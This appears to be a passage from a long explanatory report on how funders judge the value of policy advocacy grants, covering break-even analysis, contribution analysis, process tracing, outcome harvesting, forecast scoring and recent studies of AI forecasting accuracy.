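Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, is the best-known defender of break-even analysis. The official guidance treats it as one aid to judgment, but Sunstein has come close to making it the deciding test whenever an agency can't quantify everything that matters. Sunstein (2024) gives the example of a rule to improve drivers' view behind their cars, which the Department of Transportation justified partly by benefits it had not quantified. For example, many of the people at risk were very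 young children, and the driver was sometimes the child's own parent.

Break-even analysis can check such a justification. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule costs $420 million a year and prevents 30 deaths. At the standard value of $9 million per death, the benefits come to $270 million, $150 million less than the cost. The rule breaks even if preventing each death is worth $14 million. People can then argue about whether $14 million is too much to spend to prevent a toddler's death, which is a clearer question than whether the rule has important unmeasured benefits.

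Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents the method more modestly, as something analysts can offer to the president's appointees, who make the final decision.

The method works best when only one input is unknown. Sunstein (2014) describes regulations whose estimated costs and benefits both span a wide range, and regulators may not know how likely each value is. Campaigns can have the same problem. If the reform in the first example could save between 10,000 and 200,000 healthy years annually, the break-even probability at the present bar could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

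A very large prize causes a different problem, because the threshold becomes too small to judge a campaign against. If success were worth 20 trillion Coefficient Giving dollars, the $2 million campaign would need to add only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success at the present bar. Almost any campaign might do that, but nobody can tell a campaign that adds 0.01 points from one that adds 0.001. Staff who know that a grant needs to add 4 points may also easily believe that it will add 5. They can guard against this by writing down their own estimate of the campaign's effect before calculating the threshold.

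### Spending per unit of burden

When GiveWell began looking at public health regulation, it used a simple screen to choose which problems to investigate before assessing any grants. Staff listed the main causes of death and illness, dropped those that did relatively little harm or had no obvious regulatory solution, and selected nine for further study. They then estimated how much harm each problem does in low- and middle-income countries in a year, and divided donors' yearly spending on the problem by that harm. They measured harm in units equal in value to doubling one person's consumption for a year.

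| Problem | Burden, millions of units | Donors' yearly spending | Spending per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 132 | $3 million | $0.02 |
| Pesticide self-harm | 11 | $0.4 million | $0.04 |
| Lead exposure | 94 | $7 million | $0.07 |
| High-salt diets | 62 | $6 million | $0.10 |
| Tobacco | 288 | $70 million | $0.24 |
| Road and other transport injuries | 130 | $32 million | $0.25 |
| Drug use | 40 | $10 million | $0.25 |

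GiveWell published these figures in 2021. It could not say how much donors spent on the other two problems, air pollution and a lack of vitamins and minerals.

The reason for preferring a low figure is that the best opportunities usually go first, so money tends to achieve less as a field becomes crowded. Suppose each doubling of spending on a problem removes the same share of its burden. The value of the next dollar is then:

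value of next dollar = k × burden ÷ spending

Here k measures how easily money reduces the problem. If k is the same for alcohol and tobacco, the next dollar does about 11 times as much good when spent on alcohol. Tobacco would be the better choice only if its k were more than 11 times as large as alcohol's. That is possible, but a gap this large is a good reason to look at alcohol first.

The gap between lead and salt is much smaller. On the same assumption, the next dollar does only 1.3 times as much good when spent on lead as on salt, and the burden and spending figures are too inaccurate for that difference to matter. GiveWell did not consider it meaningful, and chose to investigate lead because efforts to reduce lead exposure in the United States seemed to have worked better than those to reduce salt, which is evidence about k.

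Lead's position also depends on what GiveWell counted. Deaths and disability account for only 32 million of lead's 94 million units. The rest appears to be harm to children's development, which GiveWell included for lead but not for the other problems. If that harm is excluded, donors spend about $0.22 per unit on lead, almost as much as on tobacco. GiveWell thought this inconsistency was unlikely to change which problems were most neglected, but for lead that is true only if the other problems do much less harm to children's development.

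Low philanthropic spending on a problem can also be a sign that progress is difficult. Sally Casswell, a professor who spoke to GiveWell about alcohol policy, thought the alcohol industry's lobbying had probably helped keep philanthropic spending low. The same lobbying could also make alcohol laws harder to pass. The screen also leaves out government spending.

Spending per unit of burden can therefore justify investigating a problem, but it can't show that a particular grant is cost-effective enough to fund. When GiveWell published the table, it had not finished a cost-effectiveness estimate for any opportunity in alcohol policy. It kept pesticides on its list, although their burden was only a twelfth of alcohol's, because a ban might have a large effect. It also acknowledged that extra money for a well-funded field such as tobacco control could still be highly cost-effective.

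### Money raised per dollar

If an organisation raises money for other charities, a funder can calculate the dollars raised per dollar spent instead of estimating health benefits. The fundraising group in Coefficient Giving's example had a ratio of 2.27, after a 15% deduction for money that donors might have given anyway. A donor can use this ratio to choose between giving to the group and giving directly to the charities it supports, without knowing how much good those charities do.

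Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge 10% of their income to charity. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimates that the average person who makes this pledge gives $100,000 between signing it and retiring. Whitfield credits Giving What We Can with only about $15,000 per pledge, because money given decades from now may be worth less than money given today, some of the money goes to charities that may not be highly effective, and people would have given some of it anyway. Under assumptions that a reasonable sceptic might choose, the figure is $6,000.

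An earlier evaluation valued a pledge at $24,000, after adjusting for inflation. The estimate has since fallen, mainly because Giving What We Can used to assume that the average donation stays level over time, while newer data show that it declines. Only about 30% of pledgers still record donations on the organisation's platform five years after they start. Some of the others may be giving elsewhere, but surveys found little sign that most of them are.

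Whitfield estimates that all of the organisation's work in 2023 and 2024 generated about $24 million for highly effective charities, or $6 for every dollar spent. With every input set to its sceptical value, the estimate falls to $0.90 for every dollar spent. As with the scanner, the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

A few very large donors can distort such a ratio. Giving What We Can surveyed its largest donors separately and found little or no evidence that it had affected how much they gave. It therefore excluded pledgers who gave more than $1 million a year on average and donors without a pledge who gave $140,000 or more in a year. The stricter treatment of major donors roughly halved the estimated value of donations made outside the pledge. If Whitfield had applied the average pledger's survey answers to these donors, the organisation would have claimed credit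 for millions of dollars that it probably did not influence.

Ratios from different organisations are often not comparable. Giving What We Can's ratio of 6 includes donations that pledgers are expected to make over the rest of their careers, and subtracts the value of other work its staff could have done. Coefficient Giving's ratio of 2.27 includes only money that the group had already raised, and doesn't subtract anything for the staff's other options. The two ratios therefore don't show that the first organisation is almost three times as good at raising money.

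Both ratios are also averages, but a new donor needs to know what the next dollar will raise. Giving What We Can's ratio was 30 in the evaluation for 2020 to 2022. Its yearly costs then rose about 2.5-fold while the ratio fell to a fifth of that level, so the estimated value it generated each year fell by about half. Whitfield attributes this partly to slower growth in the effective-altruism movement, the one-off costs of becoming an independent organisation, and stricter methods. The extra spending may still have helped, but anyone who gave in 2023 because the ratio was 30 would have expected far too much.

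Double counting is another risk, because several groups may have encouraged the same person to sign a pledge. To avoid it, Giving What We Can now assigns $10,000 of each pledge's value to the work that led the person to sign, whether its own or a partner's. It assigns the other $5,000 to its own work in keeping the pledger involved.

### A lower bound from the largest successes

A funder that has made many grants may want to know whether they were worth their total cost, even if most of them are impossible to value. Kremer, Gallant and colleagues (2022) found a way to check this for Development Innovation Ventures, a fund within USAID, then the American government's main aid agency. The fund made small grants to test new ideas and larger ones to expand those that worked.

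The researchers added up the cost of the whole early portfolio, including the failures. They then estimated benefits only for the successes with good data and counted everything else as zero:

return on the portfolio ≥ benefits of the measured successes ÷ cost of all grants

The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* reports that the fund supported 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012, and that nine of them reached more than a million people. Five of the nine had high-quality data on their effects: road-safety stickers, dispensers for water treatment, affordable glasses, digital attendance monitoring and software for community health workers. Duflo and Kremer (2023) put the benefits of these five at $281 million, about 17 times the cost of the whole portfolio.

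The calculation did not require a value for the other 36 innovations. If they achieved nothing, the portfolio returned $17 for every dollar, and any benefit from them would raise that figure. The portfolio would have lost money only if those innovations did more than $260 million worth of harm, or if the benefits of the five were overestimated about 17-fold.

But the result is a lower bound only in that it leaves out the benefits of the other innovations. The estimated benefits of the five could still be too high. An earlier version of the study found a return of 5 to 1, before the researchers updated their estimates and included more kinds of benefit. Other funders may also deserve part of the credit, and some of the innovations might have spread without the grants. If the fund's money caused only a tenth of the $281 million in benefits, the return was 1.7 to 1. The portfolio would break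 even if the fund's money caused about 6% of the benefits, so it is much more certain that the portfolio paid for itself than that it returned 17 to 1. Kremer also had a personal stake in the result. He disclosed that he was the fund's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations.

The Global Innovation Fund's *GIF Social Rate of Return* uses the same method but counts only the benefits the fund attributes to its own money. It divides the benefits of five innovations by the cost (about $99 million) of all 38 the fund supported from 2015 to 2018. The result is a return of at least 5 to 1.

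Such a figure is easy to apply too widely. A summary by USAID (2022) put the 17-to-1 return next to the $172 million that Development Innovation Ventures had invested since 2010, although a note explained that the return came from the early portfolio. Multiplying the two would give benefits of $2.9 billion, which nobody has measured. The same method supports a more modest claim, that the five early successes would have returned roughly $1.60 for each dollar of the whole $172 million even if every later grant achieved nothing.

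A good past return is also weak evidence of how the next portfolio will do, because it may depend on one or two lucky grants. Funds without such luck are also probably less likely to publish a study of their returns.

Funders could also use this method for advocacy. By August 2021, GiveWell had recommended about $17 million in grants for public health regulation, and the most valuable known success was Nepal's pesticide ban. GiveWell estimates that nets in Ituri save a life for every $3,700 spent, so the $17 million would have to avert about 4,600 deaths to match them. In the more favourable of the two invented cases used earlier, the grant behind the ban averts only 1,000 deaths, too few to justify the whole portfolio. But GiveWell had recommended most of the $17 million in 2021, too recently for those grants to have shown results, and the calculation counts their benefit as zero. A low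 result therefore doesn't show that the portfolio was a poor use of money.

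## How can influence be judged without a monetary figure?

A funder can count Nepal's pesticide ban as its own success only if its grantee helped bring it about. Evaluators can investigate such claims through documents and interviews without putting a value on the result. Their main methods are contribution analysis, process tracing and outcome harvesting. Some critics think funders should judge the advocates instead of any one campaign.

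### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis tests each step of a theory of change, along with other possible causes of the result. John Mayne explained the procedure in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008). The evaluator first defines the question, such as whether a charity made an important difference to a new lead-paint law, then writes out the theory of change, its assumptions and the other factors that might have produced the law. The evaluator next gathers existing evidence, drafts a "contribution story", collects more evidence on its weakest links and revises it.

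The evidence might include drafts of the law, records of meetings and studies of similar campaigns. Mayne suggests surveying experts, programme managers, beneficiaries and people who run other programmes that may have affected the result. The charity's claim fails if a necessary step didn't happen, such as if the ministry had finished its draft before the charity met anyone there. The claim is weaker if another cause, such as pressure from a trading partner, explains the law equally well. Mayne also advises asking early whether a programme of that size could plausibly have made an important difference.

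Evaluators can skip measuring later steps if earlier research covers them. A vaccination programme only has to show that it delivered the vaccines, because earlier research has shown that vaccinated people become immune. Advocacy groups can seldom do this. In the experiments in American state legislatures, for instance, lobbyists delivered their information but had no detectable effect.

Laura Hopkins, who led five evaluations of advocacy portfolios for the consultancy Itad, recommends starting with the result and working backwards. In *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (2021), she warns that evaluators who start with the campaign tend to neglect other causes. In one of her examples, a country increases its funding for an issue, partly because a rival country, which is about to host a political event on the issue, has already increased its own. A funder's grantee had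 published articles in favour of hosting that event, so the grantee's influence on the first country's decision is indirect at best.

Hopkins also describes how practice falls short of the method. Evaluators rarely have the resources to examine more than a few rival explanations in depth, and by then everyone may be tired and inclined to accept the first draft of the story. In Germany, her team couldn't get an interview with a member of parliament to check its findings while the parties were negotiating a coalition, so it had to soften some of its conclusions.

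### Process tracing

In process tracing, the evaluator lists rival explanations for a decision, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it in drafts, emails, calendars and interviews with the people involved, including opponents. Evidence of influence is weak if it fits the rival explanations just as well.

Some evaluators make this reasoning explicit with Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

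Suppose a group says that its policy brief changed the text of a bill. Before looking at the evidence, the evaluator puts the odds that this is true at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The evaluator then finds that the bill contains a wrong figure that appears elsewhere only in the brief, and judges this to be 20 times more likely if the drafters used the brief than if they didn't. Multiplying 1/4 by 20 gives odds of 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

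The table shows how other findings would have changed the same starting odds. All the probabilities are invented.

| Finding | Chance if the drafters used the brief | Chance if they didn't | Probability that they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill contains the error | 40% | 2% | 83% |
| The bill doesn't contain the error | 60% | 98% | 13% |
| The bill and the brief both use a well-known statistic | 90% | 60% | 27% |
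| The disputed clause is in a draft that seems to predate the brief | 1% | 30% | 1% |

The copied error is strong evidence for the claim, but its absence would be only weak evidence against it, because drafters who used the brief might well have left that figure out. The early draft would almost rule the claim out.

The result depends on the evaluator's judgments. An evaluator who started with odds of 1 to 49 would end up at 29% instead of 83%. If a newspaper had printed the same wrong figure, the drafters could have taken it from there. The error might then be only twice as likely if they had used the brief as if they hadn't, which would give a probability of 33% with the original starting odds.

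The copied error is also evidence only that the brief influenced the bill's text. It shows little about why the bill passed, because drafters can copy a figure from a brief into a bill that already has enough votes. To show that the brief helped the bill pass, the evaluator would need different evidence, such as an undecided legislator who cited the brief when deciding to vote for the bill. If the bill would have passed anyway, the group's influence is worth only the difference between the text as passed and the text it would have had without the brief.

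*Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) applies this reasoning to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. It argues that explicit criteria for collecting and weighing evidence reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports one's existing view. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) combines the two methods and describes this as a shift from assessing impact to assessing confidence about impact.

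### Outcome harvesting

In outcome harvesting, an outcome is a change in what a person or organisation does, such as a ministry adopting a new rule. Evaluators start by collecting outcomes that have already happened, whether or not anyone planned them, so the method suits campaigns whose goals shift.

Wilson-Grau and Britt (2012) describe the procedure in *Outcome Harvesting*. The evaluator and the people who will use the findings first agree on the questions. The evaluator then searches reports and press releases for changes, and works with the advocates to describe who changed what, when and where, and how the advocates contributed. Independent people who know about the change then say whether they agree with the description. Finally, the evaluator looks for patterns and discusses them with the users.

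One of their examples is the release of a women's rights defender, known as M.B., after five months in an Iranian prison in 2011. The Association for Women's Rights in Development said it had contributed by bringing together groups working for her release and arranging direct contact with United Nations agencies. A sample form asks an outside witness whether they agree with the description of the release and, separately, whether they agree with the description of the association's influence. A witness could confirm that Iran released M.B. but reject the claim that the association contributed, and the evaluator might then drop the outcome.

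Advocates supply much of the evidence, and they are less likely to remember or report changes for the worse than improvements. Wilson-Grau and Britt advise evaluators to warn them that a list of only successes will either seem unbelievable or suggest that they take too few risks.

*Outcome Harvesting Substantiation Decision-Making Tool* (Wilson-Grau, Serpe and colleagues, 2025) suggests approaching two or three witnesses for each outcome, since only one or two may reply, and deciding beforehand what to do if they disagree. In one of its cases, from Cambodia, a witness checked each of the 17 outcomes. Each local partner had named two or three possible witnesses, one of whom was picked at random. The random choice would not remove bias if a partner had named only its supporters. A Dutch-funded programme produced 1,700 outcome statements, too many to check one by one, so its evaluators concentrated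 on those that claimed high significance and a large contribution.

### Judging the advocates

In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, doubted that any such method could work for single campaigns. They compared two American campaigns, one of which was for health-care reform. Its advocates had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades. They had worked out the policy in advance, spent years in talks with small businesses that could have blocked it, and set aside tens of millions of dollars for grassroots work as early as 2007. Congress passed the reform in 2010.

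The campaign for cap and trade, a system of tradable permits for greenhouse-gas emissions, had many of the same strengths. It lasted more than a decade, united well-funded environmental groups behind one strategy and won support from large businesses. Its bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", in which case the result shows little about which campaign was better run.

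They also doubt that funders can learn which tactics work, because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it. They therefore recommend judging an organisation's skill, its influence among the people who work on an issue, and its ability to change tactics when the politics change. Staff at many conservative foundations did this by reading what their grantees wrote instead of asking for metrics and long reports.

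Teles and Schmitt want funders to take the longest view they can, because a victory may not last. Congress's 1986 tax reform gradually unravelled, while airline deregulation survived strong opposition. They also want funders to back a wide range of groups and approaches, accept many failures and judge the portfolio as a whole. If a funder could value its largest successes, it could use them to set a lower bound on the portfolio's value.

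A funder needs a long track record to tell whether a group is skilled. If a skilled group wins 20% of its campaigns and an ordinary group wins 10%, a funder would need to see about 80 campaigns by one group to tell which kind it was with 90% accuracy. Few groups run that many. A large portfolio might include 80 campaigns, but its overall success rate wouldn't show which groups were skilled.

Funders who follow this advice will therefore rely heavily on reputation. Teles and Schmitt call reputation and influence probably the most important thing to know about an advocacy group, and the hardest to find out. A group's competitors may judge it too harshly and its friends too generously, which favours groups with more friends for a funder to ask. MoveOn, an online campaigning group founded in 1998 and one of Teles and Schmitt's own examples, met with scepticism for years because it asked members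 for small, repeated actions instead of following the usual membership model. They say it was for a time one of the country's most effective advocacy groups, but a funder who asked around in its early years might well have turned it down.

### Did evaluators already have the tools?

In a reply published by the Stanford Social Innovation Review in May 2011, Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation wrote that advocacy evaluation had grown enormously in ten years and now had many tools and a growing base of experience. Only six years earlier, *The Challenge of Assessing Policy and Advocacy Activities* (Guthrie, Louie and colleagues, 2005) had drawn on interviews with 20 experts and concluded that no method for evaluating advocacy grants was in widespread use.

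David Devlin-Foltz, of the Aspen Institute, agreed that evaluators can rarely tell exactly who caused a change, but said they can help advocates state their assumptions and find out which were wrong. Lisa Ranghelli, of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, pointed to reports covering 13 states. The reports assessed sets of organisations over five years and checked the organisations' claims with policymakers, other groups and the media. The reports are close to what Teles and Schmitt had asked for.

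Teles and Schmitt answered that the new tools make evaluators' judgments look like the product of a method. One guide listed 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts for evaluators to choose from when modelling a campaign, so the result depended on their choices. Teles and Schmitt also thought the tools gave too little weight to opponents and too much to progress towards a single policy goal. Guthrie and colleagues had recommended setting benchmarks at the start of a grant, such as greater awareness of an issue among legislators. Teles and Schmitt thought interim victories could mislead, because a small reform may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem.

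Choosing the items takes judgment, but if an evaluator writes down the choices and what would count against the claim, other people can check them. This makes the evaluator's judgment easier to challenge than a programme officer's private opinion of a group.

### What could recent evaluations conclude?

The best test of the evaluators' case is *What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations* (Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2025), a review of 36 evaluations of lobbying and advocacy programmes. The Dutch government funded most of these programmes between 2016 and 2020, at a cost of €1.2 billion. The most common evaluation method was outcome harvesting, sometimes combined with contribution analysis. The review rated confidence in the evaluations' causal claims as high for two, medium for 19 and low for the other 15.

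The evaluations did not make clear what the programme had contributed to 69% of the outcomes in one group of programmes and 82% in the other. Few evaluators tried to rule out other causes. Interviewers often asked about the programme before asking what had changed, which encourages people to credit the programme. Most of the reported outcomes were positive, although one would expect many attempts at advocacy to fail.

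Sharma Waddington and colleagues describe one evaluation that did consider other causes. It linked an energy programme's successes partly to the decentralisation of the energy sector and to growing public concern about climate change. The programme had failed to change policy on fossil-fuel subsidies, partly because of new fossil-fuel discoveries and partly because its collaborative approach made it harder to criticise energy companies openly. A funder could use this finding when choosing the next programme's tactics.

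A low rating doesn't show that a programme had no influence. Many of the evaluations also had other aims, such as helping staff to learn, and some evaluators may have done more than they reported. The ratings do show that using a method doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Ton, Delahais and colleagues (2026) wrote *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* for the World Bank partly because evaluators were using contribution analysis in different ways. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group had found that its own evaluators underused the method or applied it inconsistently.

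Programmes that use outcome harvesting themselves also face practical problems. Changing the Way We Care (2025), which promotes family-based care for children, used the method to record changes among governments, civil society and faith-based groups in Guatemala, Kenya, Moldova, India and Haiti. It concluded that the method suited its work and helped it track progress, but reported that harvesting took a lot of time and that staff recorded data inconsistently and missed some outcomes. A country with few recorded outcomes may therefore have changed as much as one with many.

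### What the methods can't tell a funder

Hopkins says contribution analysis is unsuitable for questions about return on investment. According to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, process tracing can explain how and why a cause produced an effect, but can't estimate the net effect of a programme. These methods also don't divide credit between groups, so if several groups were all needed to pass one law, a funder who adds up their evaluations can still count that law more than once.

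Counting outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Wilson-Grau and Britt mention a United Nations fund against violence towards women whose $48 million portfolio yielded 653 outcomes, or about $74,000 each. But one outcome can be a change in a local official's practice and another a national law. They also describe an organisation that asked whether its spending had been cost-effective. The evaluator listed the outcomes by programme but could not answer the question. The gender-equity programme, for example, had few outcomes because its job was to support the other programmes.

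Some evaluators decline to judge value. Causal Map's *outcome harvesting* quotes an example from the evaluation of a programme by NIMD, a Dutch organisation that supports multiparty democracy. The evaluators said they were assessing the programme's objectives but "not the merit or value of those changes".

Suppose the group whose error appeared in the bill had received $500,000. To meet Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per healthy year, the grant would have to produce 5,000 healthy years. With an 83% chance that the brief changed the bill, the change would have to be worth about 6,000 healthy years. The 83% comes from process tracing, but only an estimate of the law's effects on health can show whether the change is worth 6,000 healthy years or 60. Without that estimate, the funder can't tell whether the work was worth $500,000 or $5,000, or whether the money would have done more good spent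 on mosquito nets.

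## What can forecasts of grant outcomes test?

Process tracing works backwards from a decision, but grantmakers can also write down forecasts before a campaign begins and check them later. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell both do this. Their records show how well staff judge how likely an outcome is, which is only one input in an estimate of a grant's return.

### From a theory of change to questions

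Suppose a charity asks for $500,000 to campaign for a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. It expects the transport ministry to draft a law, parliament to pass it and riders to obey it, so that fewer of them die. "The campaign will make good progress with the ministry" is a poor forecast, because two people could look at the same year of meetings and disagree about whether it came true. Each step needs a date and a rule that settles the answer:

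| Question | Deadline | Counts as "yes" if | Chance if the previous answer is yes | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the ministry publish a draft law? | End of 2027 | The draft is on the ministry's website and covers all riders | 60% | 60% |
| Will the law be in force? | End of 2028 | The official gazette gives a start date before the deadline | 50% | 30% |
| Will riders wear helmets? | June 2030 | A roadside count of 5,000 riders finds at least 70% wearing one | 40% | 12% |

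Someone who considers only parliament would put the chance of success at 30%, but the chance that a new law passes and gets riders to wear helmets is 12%. The questions stop at helmet use because the funder can take the effect of helmets on deaths from earlier studies. Answering the third question still requires someone to pay for the roadside count.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that past forecasts about the distant future were often too imprecise to judge. But precise questions take time to write, and one respondent in *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* said that getting five argumentative people to agree on a question's wording takes too long to do for many grants.

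### Scoring the answers

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. To check this, a funder groups its predictions by stated probability and compares each group with what happened. The Brier score puts a forecaster's accuracy into one number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a perfect score is 0. If the ministry drafts the helmet law and parliament never passes it, the three overall forecasts score (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.09. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Forecasts about one campaign are weak evidence of skill, and three linked questions provide less evidence than three separate ones, because if the answer to the first is "no", the answers to the other two must be "no" as well.

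To help a funder choose between grants, a forecaster needs good resolution as well as good calibration. Good resolution means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low probabilities to things that don't. If half of all campaigns succeed, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives the funder no help in choosing between them.

### What the funders' records show

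In 2025 Hickman reported an internal review of about 1,000 predictions by Coefficient Giving's staff. The predictions were fairly well calibrated but slightly optimistic. For example, events that staff had called about 40% likely happened about 35% of the time. If that group contained 100 predictions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

An earlier review, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022), covered 743 predictions that staff had scored as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than answering 50% every time. Calibration was reasonable except for predictions above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. Resolution was weak, at 0.037 on a scale that runs up to 0.25. A forecaster would get the same figure by sorting the predictions into two equal piles, with 71% coming true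 in one and 32% in the other. Prieto notes that staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have scored it generously. Of the scored predictions, 51% came true, but another 487 were overdue for scoring. Including the overdue predictions would raise the share to 71% if all of them had come true and lower it to 31% if none had.

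GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports on 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Staff were slightly too pessimistic about unlikely events and slightly too optimistic about likely ones. For example, events given a 10–20% chance (17% on average) happened 25% of the time. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about how soon things would happen, which affects any estimate that counts years of benefit.

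These results support using staff's probabilities as a starting point. For example, if the right probability is 35% instead of 40%, a grant's estimated return falls by an eighth, from 2,000 to 1,750. Few other inputs in an advocacy estimate are as reliable as these probabilities.

But the predictions cover many kinds of event. Prieto's examples include whether a grantee would hire analysts within months and whether the funder would want to renew the grant. Suppose staff assign a 40% probability to each of 100 events, of which 80 are outcomes such as hiring targets and 20 are changes in the law. If 32 of the first group and 3 of the second happen, the overall rate is 35%, the same as Hickman reported, but the rate for changes in the law is only 15%. A funder that wants to test its forecasts for advocacy has to score policy changes separately, and may need to wait for the results. Only 13%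 of the predictions in the 2022 review were about events four or more years away.

Even a perfect forecasting record would show only that staff estimated the chances of success well. If they gave the helmet law a 30% chance and such laws pass 30% of the time, the forecast is equally good whether the law saves 50 lives a year or 500, whether the charity deserves 80% of the credit or 10%, and whether or not parliament would have passed the law anyway. A funder could score very well by backing only campaigns that were certain to win without its money.

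### If funded, and if not funded

To estimate the grant's effect, a funder can ask for two conditional forecasts of the chance that the law passes, one if it funds the campaign and one if it doesn't. If the forecasts are 30% and 20%, the grant seems to add 10 percentage points. But the funder's decision makes one of the forecasts impossible to score. If it funds the campaign, nobody finds out whether the law would have passed without the grant.

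Scoring many grants doesn't fully solve the problem. The funder can check its "if funded" forecasts only on the campaigns it supported, and its "if not funded" forecasts only on those it turned down. Because the funder chose which campaigns to support, the two groups may differ in other ways, and forecasts that are accurate for one group may not be accurate for the other.

Suppose half of all campaigns have a supportive minister. They win 50% of the time, the others win 10% of the time, and grants make no difference to either group. The funder supports 80% of the campaigns with a supportive minister and 20% of the rest. The results are:

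Funded: 80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42% win

Not funded: 20% × 50% + 80% × 10% = 18% win

A forecaster who gave exactly these figures would be perfectly calibrated on both questions. The 24-point difference would still be no evidence of what the money did, because the difference comes entirely from the ministers.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives a political version. A bad economy in 2027 may be more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped them win. One remedy is to add the other causes to the question. Among campaigns with a supportive minister, the forecasts would then be 50% with or without the grant. Ten such yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though no study has tested how well it works.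 The method also can't account for a cause that nobody thought of.

A funder could also toss a coin to choose between equally promising campaigns, and tell the forecasters in advance that it will do so. The forecasters would then learn nothing about the minister from which campaign got the grant, so any difference between their two forecasts would have to reflect the grant's expected effect. Few funders have enough near-identical campaigns to learn much this way.

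### Do people overestimate what a policy will do?

People who plan programmes can be badly wrong about their effects. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) reports a field experiment with 808 participants in Japan. For one week in February 2024, some participants were paid for walking and others earned donations to charity. The payments raised the average by about 1,000 steps a day. The donations had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise.

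The researchers also surveyed 1,200 local government officials and 1,200 company employees who were likely to be involved in planning health programmes. Both groups greatly overpredicted the effects of charitable incentives on walking, participation and people's willingness to help others. A quarter of the local governments had already run sports events with such incentives. Overoptimism may not be the only reason for using them, because respondents also cared about their organisation's reputation, and the survey evidence suggested that charitable incentives improved it.

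Sasaki and colleagues cite a similar finding from fundraising, where professionals substantially overestimated the effect of thank-you calls, which did not change later giving. But specialists came close when they predicted how often American cities would adopt the messages they had tested.

The Japanese result matters when a funder estimates how much a successful grant is worth. The funder's staff could correctly forecast that a ministry would adopt charitable incentives, and record a success, without ever learning that the incentives did not make people walk further.

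### How good are AI forecasters?

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In a direct contest, reported in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

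The institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best humans on conditional questions. To measure causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. A funder can't replay a parliament's decisions in this way, and skill at the game may not carry over to real politics.

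The best test of forecasts of policy effects is Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. Vivalt gave AI models the plans of economics studies, almost all randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 2.5 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that happens about a third of the time.

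| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

The models' uncertainty ranges were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of the results fell inside ranges that should have contained 80%. Vivalt warns that studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast. Even so, a funder with no trial to rely on could reasonably use such a forecast as a first guess at a programme's effects.

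AI has worked badly for a different use, imitating individual trial participants. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested this on two trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, a cash payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. Estimates from four models trained on related trials and surveys were 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training on a pilot sample from the trial itself brought the estimates much closer, but they were still no more accurate than would be expected from predicting no effect. The models were older or smaller than the best ones Vivalt used and had a different task, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

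Neither study covered whether a campaign would get its law passed, and no published test seems to have scored AI forecasts against the results of advocacy grants. Research on grants has mostly dealt with applications. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the funder La Caixa uses language models to pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed, with a quick human check. The models predict reviewers' decisions, which may have little to do with what a project achieves.

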